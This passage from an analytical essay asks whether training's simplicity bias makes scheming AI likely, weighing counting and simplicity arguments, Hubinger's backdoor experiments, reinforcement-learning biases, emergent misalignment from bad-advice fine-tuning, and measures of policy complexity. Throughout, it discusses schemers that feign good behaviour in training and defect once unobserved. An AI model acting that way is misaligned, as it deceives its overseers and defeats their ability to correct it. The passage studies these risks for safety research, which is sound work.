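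The limit holds only for a goal with an average pointer, because an efficient code can give some concepts much longer strings. A goal that combines 20 separate concepts could also take 1,000 bits. If the gap is 50 bits, a prior that halves with every bit makes the simpler goal 2⁵⁰ times as probable, so the odds in favour of the schemer are about a quadrillion to one. Carlsmith, however, concludes that differences of this size are very small.

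| Gap | Share of a trillion parameters | Odds for the schemer if each bit halves the prior |
|---|---|---|
| 10 bits | 1 in 100 billion | about 1,000 to 1 |
| 50 bits | 1 in 20 billion | about 10¹⁵ to 1 |
| 10,000 bits | 1 in 100 million | about 10³⁰¹⁰ to 1 |

The middle column corresponds to Carlsmith's comparison with the model's capacity, and the last column corresponds to Hubinger's "bits underwater". Hubinger thinks a 10,000-bit gap might require a new way of training, but even that gap is tiny by Carlsmith's standard.

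Which column matters depends on why training favours simple goals. Carlsmith prefers the explanation that simpler algorithms free up parameters. If that is right, the pressure towards scheming is negligible, because fifty extra parameters would hardly improve the performance of a trillion-parameter model. The odds in the last column apply if training instead picks models with probability proportional to 2^(−K), which Carlsmith declines to assume.

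The simplicity bias could also fall somewhere in between. The simplicity-bias bound for random networks has a slope a, and each extra bit of complexity lowers the bound by a factor of 2^a. If the probabilities of goals followed a similar rule with a slope of 0.1, a 50-bit gap in complexity would mean odds of 32 to 1 in favour of the simpler goal, but with a slope of 0.02 the odds would be only 2 to 1. Researchers have estimated the slope for small Boolean functions and some other systems, but not for the goals of trained agents.

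If the gap is 50 bits or less, the objection about extra machinery becomes much stronger. Fifty bits is about six characters of text, so the difference in goals would settle which model is simpler only if the lengths of their planners were within six characters of each other. If scheming took 100 extra bits of code, the schemer would be 50 bits more complex overall, and the same prior would favour the aligned model by a quadrillion to one.

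Hubinger's comparison of the simplest model of each kind can also hide part of the schemers' advantage. Suppose every pointer takes 50 bits, so that no goal is simpler than any other, and half of the 2⁵⁰ concepts would motivate scheming. If only one concept is the intended goal, schemers as a group are still 2⁴⁹ times as probable as models with that goal, only because so many more goals would motivate scheming.

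### Counting goals and counting functions

Many people offer the counting argument alongside the simplicity argument. Its premise is that a wide range of goals would lead a model to scheme, while only a few specific goals would earn high reward without scheming. Its conclusion is that, other things equal, we should expect training to produce a schemer. Carlsmith relies on a looser version, in which there seem to be many ways for a model to end up as a schemer, so the possibility deserves substantial weight unless we have a reason to think training avoids it.

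In *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, Belrose and Pope reply with a parody of the argument. A network that generalises well has to compute a fairly specific function, while one that overfits can do almost anything on new examples. The parody concludes that we should expect networks to overfit, because there are more ways to overfit than to generalise well.

They apply this to a network that learned to add two numbers of up to four digits. There are 100 million possible pairs of numbers and 19,999 possible sums, so there are 19,999 to the power of 100 million possible functions, a number with about 430 million digits. The network trained on 992 examples, which rule out all but a tiny share of these functions. The number of remaining functions still has about 430 million digits, and almost all of them get nearly every new sum wrong, but the network still learned to add numbers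 it had not seen.

Networks can also overfit badly. Belrose and Pope cite work by Tom Goldstein and colleagues, who trained networks to fail on held-out examples. These networks fitted the training data almost perfectly but did no better than chance on new data. Their weights were often close to those of networks that generalised well, so ordinary training could have reached them but didn't.

Belrose and Pope blame the principle of indifference, which gives every possibility the same probability when we have no reason to favour any of them. Its results depend on how we divide up the possibilities. For instance, if we divide them into "the model schemes" and "the model doesn't scheme", the probability of scheming is 50%.

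Hubinger replied that the parody is wrong to count functions. He thinks no counting argument should, because many different programs or weight settings compute the same function. Suppose programs are 1,000 bits long, a rule for addition takes 100 bits, and a table of the training examples takes 600. A program with the rule has 900 bits left over that can take any value, so there are 2⁹⁰⁰ such programs. A program with the table has only 400 bits left over, whether or not it uses them to choose answers for new sums, so there are 2⁴⁰⁰. Counting programs therefore predicts that the network will learn to add.

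A commenter on Belrose and Pope's essay concludes that the counting argument and the simplicity argument are the same. Every bit that a specification leaves open doubles the number of programs that satisfy it, so a specification ten bits shorter is satisfied by 1,024 times as many programs. The commenter imagines a program that begins with "the goal is" and takes the rest from whatever happens to be in the computer's memory. This program is shorter than one that contains the full text "the goal is helpfulness", and the resulting goal will almost certainly be a bad one.

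Another reader asks what counting goals adds to the argument if we weight them by simplicity. Most lottery tickets lose, so we can expect any given ticket to lose, and that inference depends on every ticket having the same chance. But if a coin lands heads 600 times in 1,000 tosses, we can be confident that its bias is close to 0.6, even though almost every possible guess about the bias is wrong.

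Hubinger's reply successfully defends counting against the parody, but the argument for scheming then needs more evidence. One can easily see that most goals would motivate scheming, but it is much harder to show that more weight settings produce schemers than aligned models. Belrose objected that this is an empirical claim that could easily be false, and Hubinger agreed that we don't understand the space of weights well enough to do the count effectively.

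Carlsmith defends the looser version with an analogy. Bob goes to a restaurant in a city with a thousand Chinese restaurants, a hundred Mexican ones and one Indian one. If we know nothing about his tastes, it seems reasonable to give a high probability to his choosing a Chinese one. Suppose we then learn that he played golf last weekend, although the city has a thousand cinemas and only a hundred golf courses. Counting would have misled us about his weekend, but that is little evidence about where he eats.

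Similarly, Carlsmith thinks the fact that networks don't overfit is evidence against scheming only if training favours some property that networks which generalise well have and schemers lack. The obvious candidate is simplicity, but then the disagreement is again about whether schemers are simpler.

Belrose and Pope give a second parody of the simplicity argument. An overfitting network can do something very simple outside the training set, such as always giving the same answer, while a network that generalises has to do something complicated there. By this reasoning, overfitting should be simpler than generalising. Carlsmith answers that it doesn't seem simple to fit the training data and then switch to a completely different function.

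The addition example supports him, at least for program length. A program that adds correctly on the 992 training examples and outputs zero for everything else has to specify which examples those are. If they were chosen at random from the 100 million pairs, the list takes about 18,000 bits, while ordinary addition takes one short line. A schemer doesn't need such a list, because it pursues the same goal everywhere and uses its world model to judge whether it is still in training.

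### The hydrogen prediction

If a schemer can have the simplest possible long-term goal, training a model to get gold coins could produce a schemer whose goal is hydrogen. Carlsmith doubts this prediction, which follows only if training selects very strongly for simple goals and the route training takes doesn't matter.

The usual stories about schemers involve a different kind of goal. A model trained on collecting gold coins ends up wanting gold things for all time, for instance, or wanting to follow its curiosity. Such goals fit much better with Hubinger's other picture, in which the final goal depends on the path training takes. In that picture, training turns proxies that a model learned early on into long-term goals, so a model that wanted coins in the current episode comes to want coins forever. This argument for scheming doesn't depend on the final goal being simple. Finding a schemer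 that wanted gold would therefore support the path-dependent picture over the simplicity argument.

Carlsmith points out that if concepts that were important in training are easier to turn into goals, as a defender of the simplicity argument could say, the same is true of the intended goal and reward, since both are very important in training. Suppose the pointer to hydrogen takes 20 bits, the pointer to "gold coins forever" takes 24, and the pointer to the intended goal takes 30. The simplest schemer's goal is then hydrogen, which is 10 bits simpler than the intended goal. If importance in training shortens a pointer by 12 bits, "gold coins forever" takes 12 bits and the intended goal takes 18, while hydrogen still takes 20. The simplest schemer's goal is now gold, as in the usual stories, but it is only 6 bits simpler than the intended goal.

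Strong selection for simplicity may also remove the motive for scheming. A schemer behaves well in training because it expects its goal to survive. If it knows that training will keep replacing its goal with simpler ones, good behaviour won't protect the goal. According to Carlsmith, Hubinger suggests that the model would instead see some chance that it is the one that training's biases favour, and conclude that it should be the kind of model that also performs well. Carlsmith doesn't see why a model would believe this if it could tell that its goal wasn't the simplest.

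### Do compressed concepts lead to extreme goals?

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, gives a different argument for expecting goals like hydrogen. More intelligent agents compress what they know, explaining more of the world with fewer, more general concepts. Their goals consist of the same concepts, so they should become simpler too. The simplest goals tend to be extreme ones, such as filling the universe with copies of one small pattern. Ngo compares this to people who are drawn to hedonic utilitarianism, the view that only pleasure and suffering count morally, and who care at least somewhat about arranging matter to produce as much pleasure as possible.

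A commenter objected that Ngo uses "compressed" in two senses. Let f be the function that turns an agent's observations into features, such as "dog", and let U be the function that gives those features a value. The agent's goal is then U(f(observation)). The features are compressed if only a few of them are active at a time and those few are enough for predicting and acting. But this doesn't make f simple, because a network may need a million weights to turn the pixels of any photograph of a dog into one active "dog" feature.

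If we count the weights in f, a goal about dogs is complex, and better compression could make it even more so. If we don't count them, because the world model contains f anyway, wanting more dogs and wanting more hydrogen could each take a single weight in U. Compression by itself doesn't give the agent an extreme goal in either case.

Ngo replied that the representation of a dog should include the features for fur, mouth, nose and barking, because otherwise every concept with its own neuron would be equally simple and the notion of simplicity would be useless. The commenter answered that someone who meets a dog in the street and wonders whether it will bark needs to know little more than that it is a dog.

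This is the same disagreement as the one about pointers. Ngo's reply again counts the complexity of representing a concept, but every capable agent has to represent that concept whatever its goals are. His argument would be stronger if he could show that concepts with fewer parts are also easier to use as goals, but Carlsmith could find no general reason to expect this.

### A bias against sudden changes

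Belrose and Pope also object that it isn't clear which kind of simplicity the argument is about. On one reading, "simple" just means "likely", which is Carlsmith's trivial sense. They would rather look at the biases researchers have found in real networks. Belrose, who was researching how to characterise these biases, would be "shocked" if they had anything to do with Kolmogorov complexity.

One such bias favours low-frequency functions, whose outputs change little as their inputs change. Belrose and Pope argue that this counts against scheming, because a schemer must change its behaviour dramatically in response to subtle signs that it is no longer in a test.

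The argument is weaker if we measure the bias by average sensitivity, one of the complexity measures compared earlier. Suppose a model observes 20 yes-or-no signs and behaves well unless all 20 indicate that it could get away with misbehaving. Only one of the 1,048,576 combinations triggers bad behaviour, so the average sensitivity is about 0.00004. A model that starts a task when its user says yes and stops when the user says no has an average sensitivity of 1. By this measure, the treacherous model is almost as simple as one that always behaves the same way, and much simpler than the obedient one.

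Measuring the largest change would give a different result. When all 20 signs are present, changing any one of them switches the schemer back to good behaviour, so its maximum sensitivity is 20. Belrose and Pope's argument therefore depends on whether training penalises rare sudden changes or only frequent ones. It also depends on how often the signs occur together, and real signs that a model has left training would probably do so far more often than one time in a million.

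Hubinger responded by citing experiments in which his team had trained language models to behave badly in response to a particular cue, while reasoning deceptively about it. Further safety training removed this behaviour from small models but not from large ones. Hubinger considers this strong evidence that training by itself won't get rid of deceptive reasoning. A critic objected that the researchers had put the behaviour there, and that deceptive reasoning a model developed in pursuit of its own goal might respond differently to training. Hubinger then conceded that the results were not definitive. They do show that a large network can keep a sudden change of behaviour through further training, but the low-frequency argument is about how likely training is to produce such a change.

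## From classifiers to reinforcement-learning and language-model agents

Most of the evidence that training preserves a simplicity bias comes from networks that label digits, photographs or short strings of bits. The third premise of the inference is that training also preserves this bias in agents. Agents trained from scratch and language models need separate treatment, because a language model's weights already encode a great deal before it is trained as an agent.

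According to the Bayesian-sampler argument for classifiers, gradient descent roughly samples from the posterior obtained by conditioning the prior P(f) on the training data.

### What changes when a network acts

The prior carries over easily. *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* defines the map from weights to functions for supervised models, but a policy is also a function, so P(f) can be the probability that random weights produce a particular policy f. The other two parts are harder to extend.

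An agent's training data depends on its policy, whereas conditioning a prior on data assumes that the examples are the same whatever the network does. Suppose a robot passes through a series of rooms, each with a left door that gives a reward of 0.5 and a right door that gives 1. If it starts out going right 1% of the time, it finds the better reward about once in 100 rooms. By then it may go left so reliably that it hardly ever tries the right door again. Another robot with the same architecture might happen to try the right door early and learn from quite different data.

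*Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues, 2026) partly fixes this by reweighting episodes. Suppose the robot goes right with probability 0.01, and we want to evaluate a policy that goes right half the time. Each episode in which the robot went right then counts 50 times. The average is correct for the new policy, provided the robot had some chance of doing everything that policy might do, because reweighting can't supply data on actions the robot never tries.

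Reinforcement learning also replaces labels with rewards. A label rules out every function that gives a different output for that input. A reward scores a whole episode, so conditioning on it reduces the weight of worse policies without ruling any out. Let G be a policy's regret, the gap between the best possible average reward and its own. In the version Elliott and colleagues use, n episodes multiply a policy's prior weight by about e^(−nG). A policy with a regret of 0.01 keeps 37% of its weight after 100 episodes and about 0.005% after 1,000.

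Rewards also carry little information. Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) point out in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* that if a model makes k attempts at a problem and each one passes or fails, the rewards carry at most k bits. A worked solution can carry far more. The prior should therefore matter more in reinforcement learning, because there is less evidence to overcome it.

An agent's errors also compound over time. Mislabeling an image doesn't affect which image a classifier sees next, but an agent's mistake can put it in a situation that was rare in training, where the data hardly constrain its policy. At the trained networks' error rate in the handwritten-digit experiment (1.88%), an agent would have a 15% chance of completing 100 independent steps without a mistake, compared with 20% at the posterior's rate (1.61%). Real steps aren't independent, so the gap could be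 larger. Compounding doesn't change the prior, and conditioning can account for it because the reward covers the whole episode. But it weakens the evidence that training resembles sampling from the posterior, because that evidence came from test images much like the training images.

Finally, a small change in a policy can cause a large change in behaviour. On the ten-by-ten grid, a robot might follow the rule "go right until the edge, then go up" except in the cell just below the target, where it goes down. Its policy differs from the rule in one cell out of 100, but it gets stuck from 90 of the 100 starting cells. Elliott and colleagues cite 2022 work that plotted reward against changes in the weights and found cliffs and plateaus. P(f) is still well defined, but a test of sampling would have to compare what agents achieve as well as how many of their actions match.

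### Simplicity scores for random policy networks

Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *SimBa*, measured the simplicity of randomly initialised networks built for reinforcement learning. They gave each network two input numbers between −100 and 100, and recorded its single output at 90,000 points on a grid. The result is like a greyscale picture, which they split into waves of different frequencies k. A network's complexity is the average frequency, weighted by the strength of each wave:

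c(f) = Σ k × strength(k) / Σ strength(k).

If 80% of the strength is at frequency 1 and 20% is at frequency 6, the complexity c(f) is 2. The simplicity score is the average of 1/c(f) over 100 random draws of the weights.

SimBa is a network design that rescales the agent's observations, gives the signal a direct path around each block of layers, and rescales the signal before the output. The direct path and the rescaling before the output both raised the simplicity score. On hard tasks with simulated humanoids and dogs, the complete design earned 550 points more than a plain network. As the networks grew from 0.1 to 17 million weights, SimBa's performance improved while the plain network's declined. Across 12 architectures, the correlation between simplicity score and reward was 0.54, or 0.79 among those that rescale observations.

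So the prior in these networks can favour simple functions, and designers can strengthen this bias, but the study does not show that trained policies are simple. Lee and colleagues scored untrained networks because the shifting data in reinforcement learning make trained ones hard to compare. They relied on earlier work, including the studies of random Boolean networks, to assume that training keeps the bias, which is the assumption in question here. The correlation with reward isn't enough to confirm it, because the same components might help by making training more stable, and because eight of the 12 architectures were variants of SimBa.

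The benefit may also have little to do with the policy, the network that chooses actions. Enlarging it tended to hurt, while enlarging the critic, a second network trained to predict reward, generally helped. Lee and colleagues suggest that the policy may have less to learn. Zhang, Li and colleagues report that penalising effective degree improved generalisation in reinforcement learning. This shows that simplicity can be useful to an agent, but not that agents acquire it without the penalty.

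### When a simpler policy beats a better one

Elliott and colleagues studied agents during training. They analyzed theoretically how the posterior divides probability between regions of weight space as episodes accumulate. A region gets more probability if its policy has low regret, and also if many nearby weight settings perform almost as well.

The local learning coefficient, λ, measures how rare such settings are. The volume of nearby weight settings whose regret is within ε of the policy's is roughly proportional to ε^λ. Making ε ten times smaller shrinks this volume by a factor of ten when λ is 1 and by a factor of 1,000 when λ is 3. When λ is low, the weights can vary in many ways without harming the policy, which is what the paper means by a simple policy.

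After n episodes, a region's score (its free energy) is approximately

F = nG + λ ln n,

and the region with the lowest score gets most of the posterior. Suppose one policy is simpler by δλ but has more regret by δG. The two policies tie when

n / ln n = δλ / δG.

If δλ is 20 and δG is 0.1, the ratio δλ/δG is 200, and the two policies have equal posterior weight after about 1,460 episodes. Before that, the posterior gives more weight to the simpler policy, even though that policy earns less reward. If δG is 0.01 instead, the weights become equal after about 19,800 episodes. If both policies have the same regret, the simpler one keeps the greater weight however long training lasts.

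This resembles the compression account of classifiers, in which a complex rule had to make up for the 40 extra bits in its description. Here the penalty for complexity also grows with the amount of data, but only logarithmically, so any fixed advantage in reward outweighs it with enough data.

To test the theory, the team used a simplified version of the mouse-and-cheese mazes of Abdel Sadek and colleagues. The mouse moves around an 11-by-11 grid and gets more reward the sooner it reaches the cheese. In the main runs, the cheese was in the top-left corner in 40% of episodes and in a random cell in the rest. Training went through three phases, separated by sudden changes. The values of λ are averages over 25 networks.

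| Phase | What the mouse does | Estimated λ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Goes up or left at random, wherever the cheese is | 28 |
| 2 | Heads for the top-left corner, passing through the cheese if it is on the way | 126 |
| 3 | Goes straight to the cheese | 329 |

At each transition, regret dropped sharply and λ rose sharply, as the theory predicts. Not every run had all three phases. When the agent gave more weight to distant rewards, so that a detour reduced its return by less, it stayed in phase 1 longer and sometimes skipped phase 2.

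If a designer stopped training in phase 2, the mouse would go to the corner and only occasionally reach the cheese. The goal ascribed to it would be a proxy that further training would have replaced. If the cheese had been in the corner in every episode, the two goals would have had equal regret in training, so there would have been no pressure to replace the proxy.

This is better evidence about agents than the SimBa scores, because it follows policies through training. But the theory describes an idealised Bayesian learner, and Elliott and colleagues leave open how it relates to gradient descent. Their predictions for real training are qualitative, and a learner that learned the easiest improvement first could produce the same sequence. The main theorem also assumes that no episode can beat the best policy's expected reward through luck. This holds in a deterministic maze but fails in many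 real tasks.

λ is also difficult to use for comparing goals because the same policy can have different values of λ, depending on how a network encodes it. Late in phase 3, for example, λ drifted downwards while the mouse's policy stayed about the same. Elliott and colleagues suggest, but have not tested, that an agent trained in many environments might learn to acquire resources everywhere, because a single general habit could be simpler than many tailored policies.

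### Pretrained weights as the prior

Developers train a language model to predict text, then fine-tune it with examples or rewards to follow instructions and use tools. P(f) is the wrong prior for fine-tuning because it describes a network with random weights, whereas fine-tuning starts from the pretrained weights θ₀. A better candidate is P(f | θ₀), the probability that a small random change to θ₀ produces the function f.

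A goal that takes a long program to specify could need a much smaller change to a pretrained model's weights than a goal that takes a short one. For example, a writing assistant could be fine-tuned to write kindly or to write sentences with an odd number of letters. Nobody knows a short program that recognises kindness, while counting letters takes one line. But a pretrained model probably represents kindness already, so fine-tuning may only need to link that representation to the model's behaviour. Pretraining gives the model little incentive to track whether the number of letters is odd. This is also hard to learn, because the model reads text in chunks of several letters and parity over long inputs is difficult for transformers to compute.

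Pretraining can shorten a goal's description but cannot noticeably lengthen it, because a program can ignore extra information. The conditional complexity K(f | θ₀) is therefore never much greater than K(f), and the odd-letter goal still has a short description. Pretraining can make a goal harder to reach only by a different measure, such as how far the weights have to move.

Reinforcement learning can train a model by making a very small change to it. Morris and colleagues used it to train Qwen2.5-7B, which has 7.6 billion weights, on school mathematics problems while adjusting only 13 numbers, which take up 26 bytes (208 bits). A fixed recipe spread these numbers across the network. The model solved 91% of the test problems, compared with 83% when the team adjusted the same number of parameters by supervised fine-tuning. The paper gives two figures for the model's accuracy before training,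 76% and 88%, so it is unclear how much the model improved.

A program that solves such problems from scratch would be enormous, but 208 bits and the recipe were enough to specify a good solver near the pretrained model. The model presumably had most of the skill already, and Morris and colleagues mention evidence that Qwen may have seen similar problems in pretraining. They also found that larger models need smaller updates to reach 95% of their best performance. If the same is true of goals, differences in the size of the update each goal needs could shrink as models grow.

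Anguita, Locatello and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of How Pretraining Shapes Inductive Bias in Fine-Tuning*, derive the bias exactly for a very simple network, which outputs a weighted sum of its input features. Each feature's weight comes from multiplying adjustable numbers in two layers. Under some conditions, fine-tuning picks the solution that fits the new data and minimises

Σ (new weight)² / |pretrained weight|,

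added up over all the features.

In the robot example, the green door is always on the left, so either colour or position predicts the reward. If pretraining gave colour a weight of 4 and position a weight of 0.25, and the two new weights have to add up to 1, the lowest-penalty solution gives colour 0.94 and position 0.06. Swapping the pretrained weights gives position 0.94, even though the fine-tuning data are the same. In this example, which feature is simpler depends entirely on pretraining.

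Under other conditions, the same kind of network ignores its pretraining. The outcome depends on the scale of the starting weights in each layer and on how the output layer is reset before fine-tuning. The team pretrained image networks on 98 classes of photographs, fine-tuned them on two more, and found that changing these scales affected accuracy broadly as predicted. The exact result covers only linear networks. It shows that pretrained weights can act as the prior, but showing that they do so in language models would require separate evidence.

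Reinforcement learning seems to strengthen the pretrained model's influence on the final policy. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) argue that when several policies solve a new task, reinforcement learning favours the one whose outputs are closest to the original model's. They measure closeness by KL divergence, which compares the probabilities two models give to the same outputs.

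Suppose a model answers a question wrongly with probability 0.5 and gives one of two correct answers the rest of the time, A with probability 0.4 and B with 0.1. If we discard the wrong answers and rescale, A gets 0.8 and B gets 0.2, a divergence of 1 bit from the original model. This is the same conditioning step as before, applied to answers instead of functions, and it keeps the odds between A and B unchanged. Supervised training on examples that always give B would instead push B's probability towards 1 and the divergence towards 3.3 bits.

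Shenfeld and colleagues prove that training on rewards finds the successful policy closest to the starting one when rewards are pass-or-fail and the set of possible policies is convex, meaning that it contains every mixture of its members. Real networks may not meet the second condition. In experiments with language models and a robot-control model, reinforcement learning still preserved old abilities better than supervised fine-tuning that reached the same performance on the new task. The researchers compared four training methods and found that the benefit came from learning from the model's own answers, and that penalising wrong answers made little difference. Training on data that the agent generates itself, which complicates conditioning for an agent trained from scratch, thus helps keep a pretrained agent near its starting point.

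### Why bad medical advice spreads

Emergent misalignment lets researchers compare two solutions to the same fine-tuning task. In 2025 Betley and colleagues found that models fine-tuned to write insecure code also gave harmful answers to unrelated questions. *Narrow Misalignment is Hard, Emergent Misalignment is Easy* (Soligo, Turner and colleagues, 2025) examines why a model doesn't learn only the narrow task.

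Researchers fine-tuned a chat model on 6,000 examples of bad medical advice. To confine the bad advice to medicine, they had to penalize the model whenever its answers on other subjects moved away from the original model's. Mixing in good advice on other subjects did not work. When a sixth of the examples were bad, the model still became generally misaligned, and when the bad examples were diluted enough to prevent this, it gave bad medical advice less than 5% of the time.

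| | General solution | Narrow solution |
|---|---|---|
| Bad medical advice | about 60% of answers | up to 65% |
| Misaligned answers to general questions | about 40% | 0% |
| Loss on the medical examples | lower | higher |
| Best size (norm) of the change | smaller | usually larger |
| Loss when noise disturbs the change | rises more slowly | rises faster |

The comparison held for three ways of changing the model. The smallest change added a single vector to the model's activations, and the largest used an adapter, which is a small set of extra weights. To test stability, the researchers mixed random noise into each solution while keeping its overall size fixed. They also continued training from a narrow solution without the penalty, and the model went back to the general solution.

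This is evidence about norm and stability, but it doesn't clearly show that training favors simplicity over accuracy, because the general solution also fits the training data better. Commenters on the post hypothesize that it fits better because the narrow model has to judge whether each question is medical. Suppose the general model always gives the training answer a probability of 0.9, while the narrow model gives it 0.95 on 99 questions and 0.001 on one that it misclassifies as dental. The narrow model does slightly better on 99 questions, but the one confident mistake raises its average loss to 0.17 bits, compared with 0.15 for the general model.

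Another commenter objected that an extra penalty would likely raise the loss on the medical examples, so the higher loss is weak evidence about the narrow solution itself. This seems right about the loss, but it does not explain why the model moved away from the narrow solution after the penalty was removed.

The general solution changes the weights less than the narrow one but changes behaviour more. Its KL divergence from the original model is about twice as large, even on medical questions. If reinforcement learning tends to make small changes in behaviour, it might lead to narrow solutions more often than supervised fine-tuning does. Soligo and colleagues used supervised fine-tuning, so they did not test this.

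Later work mostly supports the idea that the general solution is easier to reach. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) cite a 2026 paper by Soligo's group that reached the same conclusion, and in most of their own runs, lower loss on the narrow task came with more general misalignment. According to the paper's conference abstract, they tried 29 learning-rate schedules, and none gave better general alignment at a similar or lower loss. They tested these schedules on only one model and one kind of bad advice.

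They also found that the pretrained model partly determines the result. A model's internal response to a question before fine-tuning predicted between 20% and 50% of the variation in how harmless its answers were afterwards. But different training data produced different patterns of misalignment in the same model, so the prior doesn't fully explain the result. *Emergent and Subliminal Misalignment Through the Lens of Data-Mediated Transfer* (2026) emphasizes the data more, and reports that misalignment spreads more readily to questions whose underlying structure is similar to that of the training prompts.

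Some of the effect may be less stable than it looks. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), a few good examples at first seemed to realign a misaligned model almost immediately. Most of this apparent recovery depended on the lengths of the responses, and after the researchers equalized them, they could repeatedly misalign and realign the model. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) describes the reason for the broad spread as contested and cites work in which the measured amount of misalignment changed substantially when different judges scored the same answers.

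### A trait or a goal?

"Behave badly" is an informative goal to ascribe to the fine-tuned model, because it predicts the model's answers on subjects that were not in the training data. But it is very different from the goals in the argument about scheming. The tests mostly asked for single answers, so they could not show whether the model would pursue anything over a long task, and about 60% of its answers to general questions were not misaligned. A common explanation, which the forum post *We need a better way to evaluate emergent misalignment* summarises, is that fine-tuning makes the model adopt a misaligned persona. A model could adopt such a persona without planning towards any particular outcome.

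We also can't tell from the experiments whether fine-tuning favours short programs or small changes to pretrained weights. "Give bad advice" is shorter than "give bad advice if the question is medical" in almost any language, so both hypotheses predict the general solution. A better test would use training data that fit two goals, one with a shorter program and one that needs a smaller change to the weights, such as writing an odd number of letters and writing kindly.

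Program length does not explain why bad medical advice and a wish for world domination go together. They probably do because people who do one kind of harm in the pretraining text often do others, so the model has one simple way to represent them all. If so, how simply a model can represent a goal depends heavily on what people have written, and the intended goal may be simple for the same reason. One commenter on the post by Soligo and colleagues suggests that this is probably why training models to be helpful, honest and harmless works as well as it does.

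## Measuring the complexity of a trained agent's policy or objective

To test whether training favours simple goals, researchers need a measure of how complex an agent's goal is. They must be able to compute it for a trained network, which rules out Kolmogorov complexity itself. They must also fix its details, such as the description language and the test inputs, before they know which goal the agent learned. The measure has to apply to goals as well as behaviour, so that researchers can compare the goal an agent learned with others it might have learned. Several measures of an agent's policy are easy to compute, but they don't measure the complexity of its goal.

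### Compressing a record of actions

The experiments on random networks scored a function by compressing the full list of its outputs. Nobody can list the outputs of an agent that sees camera images, but one can record what it does for a while and compress the record. Saanum, Éltető and colleagues (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning with Simple Sequence Priors*, did this while training simulated bodies to walk, hop and swim. They used LZ4, an ordinary file-compression program, and reduced the agent's reward at each step according to how much its latest action lengthened the compressed record:

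cost of action aₜ = length of compressed (aₜ₋τ … aₜ) − length of compressed (aₜ₋τ … aₜ₋₁),

where τ is the number of earlier actions in the record. Joint movements are continuous numbers that rarely repeat exactly, so one has to round them first, and the score depends on how coarse the rounding is.

On most of the eight tasks, agents trained with this penalty learned faster than agents trained with SAC, the standard method the penalty builds on. In another version, a small transformer learned to predict the agent's next action from its previous ones, and the agent got a bonus for being predictable. These agents held some joints still and switched others between two extremes. One walker pushed itself along mostly with its left leg. So a penalty can make behaviour compressible without ruining it, but these results don't show that ordinary training does the same.

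The compressed size of a record also depends on the complexity of both the agent and its environment. In the training rooms, the green door is always on the left, so a robot that goes to the green door produces the record LLLL…, which compresses to almost nothing. If the door's position is random, the same robot's record looks like coin flips. Encoding that record would take almost no extra bits given a list of the door's positions, but LZ4 would not find the connection if the observations were camera images.

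### How much the actions depend on the state

Mutual information avoids this problem by comparing actions with the states in which the agent takes them. Wu and Sims (2026), in *Policy Complexity, Reaction Time, and Bounded Rationality in Reinforcement Learning*, define a policy's complexity as

I(A; S) = average of log₂ [π(a | s) / p(a)],

where π(a | s) is the probability of action a in state s, and p(a) is how often the agent takes that action overall.

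Suppose the green door is on the left in half the rooms and on the right in the other half, and a robot goes to it 90% of the time. It goes left half the time overall, so its score is 0.9 × log₂(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × log₂(0.1/0.5), or about 0.53 bits. A robot that always goes to the green door scores 1 bit, and one that always goes left scores 0.

But if the green door is on the left in every room, the last two robots both score 0, because neither ever varies its action. Mutual information therefore can't distinguish the intended goal from the proxy on the training data. It also doesn't measure how hard the action is to compute from the state. A robot that collects boxes with an odd number of lit lamps scores 1 bit, and so does a robot that looks at only one lamp. A robot that follows a random table with a million entries scores almost exactly 1 bit too.

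Wu and Sims subtracted a multiple of this score from the reward in two small gridworlds. When they moved the hazards, agents with a larger penalty lost less reward at first but earned less in the end.

The same agent can look simple when measured by compression and complex when measured by mutual information. Suppose a robot patrols a corridor with two cells, going right from the left cell and left from the right cell. Its record of actions is RLRL…, which has an LZ complexity of 21 over 128 steps under the formula used for random networks, close to the minimum of 7. But the robot's position fully determines its action, so the mutual information between them is 1 bit, the maximum for two actions.

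| Robot | LZ complexity of 128 actions | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|
| Patrols the corridor | 21 | 1 bit |
| Flips a coin at every step | typically above 140 | 0 bits |

Acting randomly raises a robot's LZ score but not its mutual information, while responding to the state in a regular way raises its mutual information but not its LZ score. Anyone who claims that training favours simple policies has to say in advance whether the random robot or the regular one is simpler.

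### A polynomial fitted to the network

The effective degree that Zhang and colleagues compared with weight norm uses the network's outputs, so it stays the same if one rescales the weights without changing the function. And unlike the SimBa score, which Lee and colleagues computed for untrained networks, it can follow a network through training. It comes from a polynomial fitted to the outputs along a line between two inputs. If c_k is the coefficient for degree k, the effective degree is

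ED = Σ |c_k| × k,

averaged over many pairs of inputs. If the coefficient is 0.6 for degree 1 and 0.1 for degree 8, ED is 0.6 + 0.8 = 1.4. Without the small wiggle of degree 8, it would be only 0.6.

In the ResNet experiment with 27 combinations of settings, effective degree had a correlation of 0.94 with the gap between training and test accuracy. However, the team computed both a raw and a normalised version and reported whichever correlated better, so they did not completely fix the measure in advance, though they allowed similar freedom for the rival sharpness measures. In a network learning modular division, effective degree rose while the network memorised its examples, peaked around the time the network began to generalise, and then fell, whereas the weight norm rose throughout.

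The team also penalised effective degree in agents that played four video games, training them on 500 levels of each game and testing them on new levels. They applied the penalty only to the policy network, because the critic may need to represent sudden changes in expected reward. But a point halfway between two screens usually isn't a screen the game could show, so the score partly measures the policy's behaviour on inputs the agent will never see. For text, the team had to interpolate between internal representations of the words.

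One of their tests shows that a low complexity score doesn't rule out proxies. Each image joined a handwritten 0 or 1 to a photograph of a car or truck, and either half was enough to determine the label. Networks trained with and without the penalty both classified about 99.9% of test images correctly. When the team randomised the digits, accuracy fell to about 48% for both, while randomising the photographs made no difference. Both networks had relied on the digits, so penalising complexity would not have helped designers who wanted a network that recognises vehicles.

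### Bits in the weights

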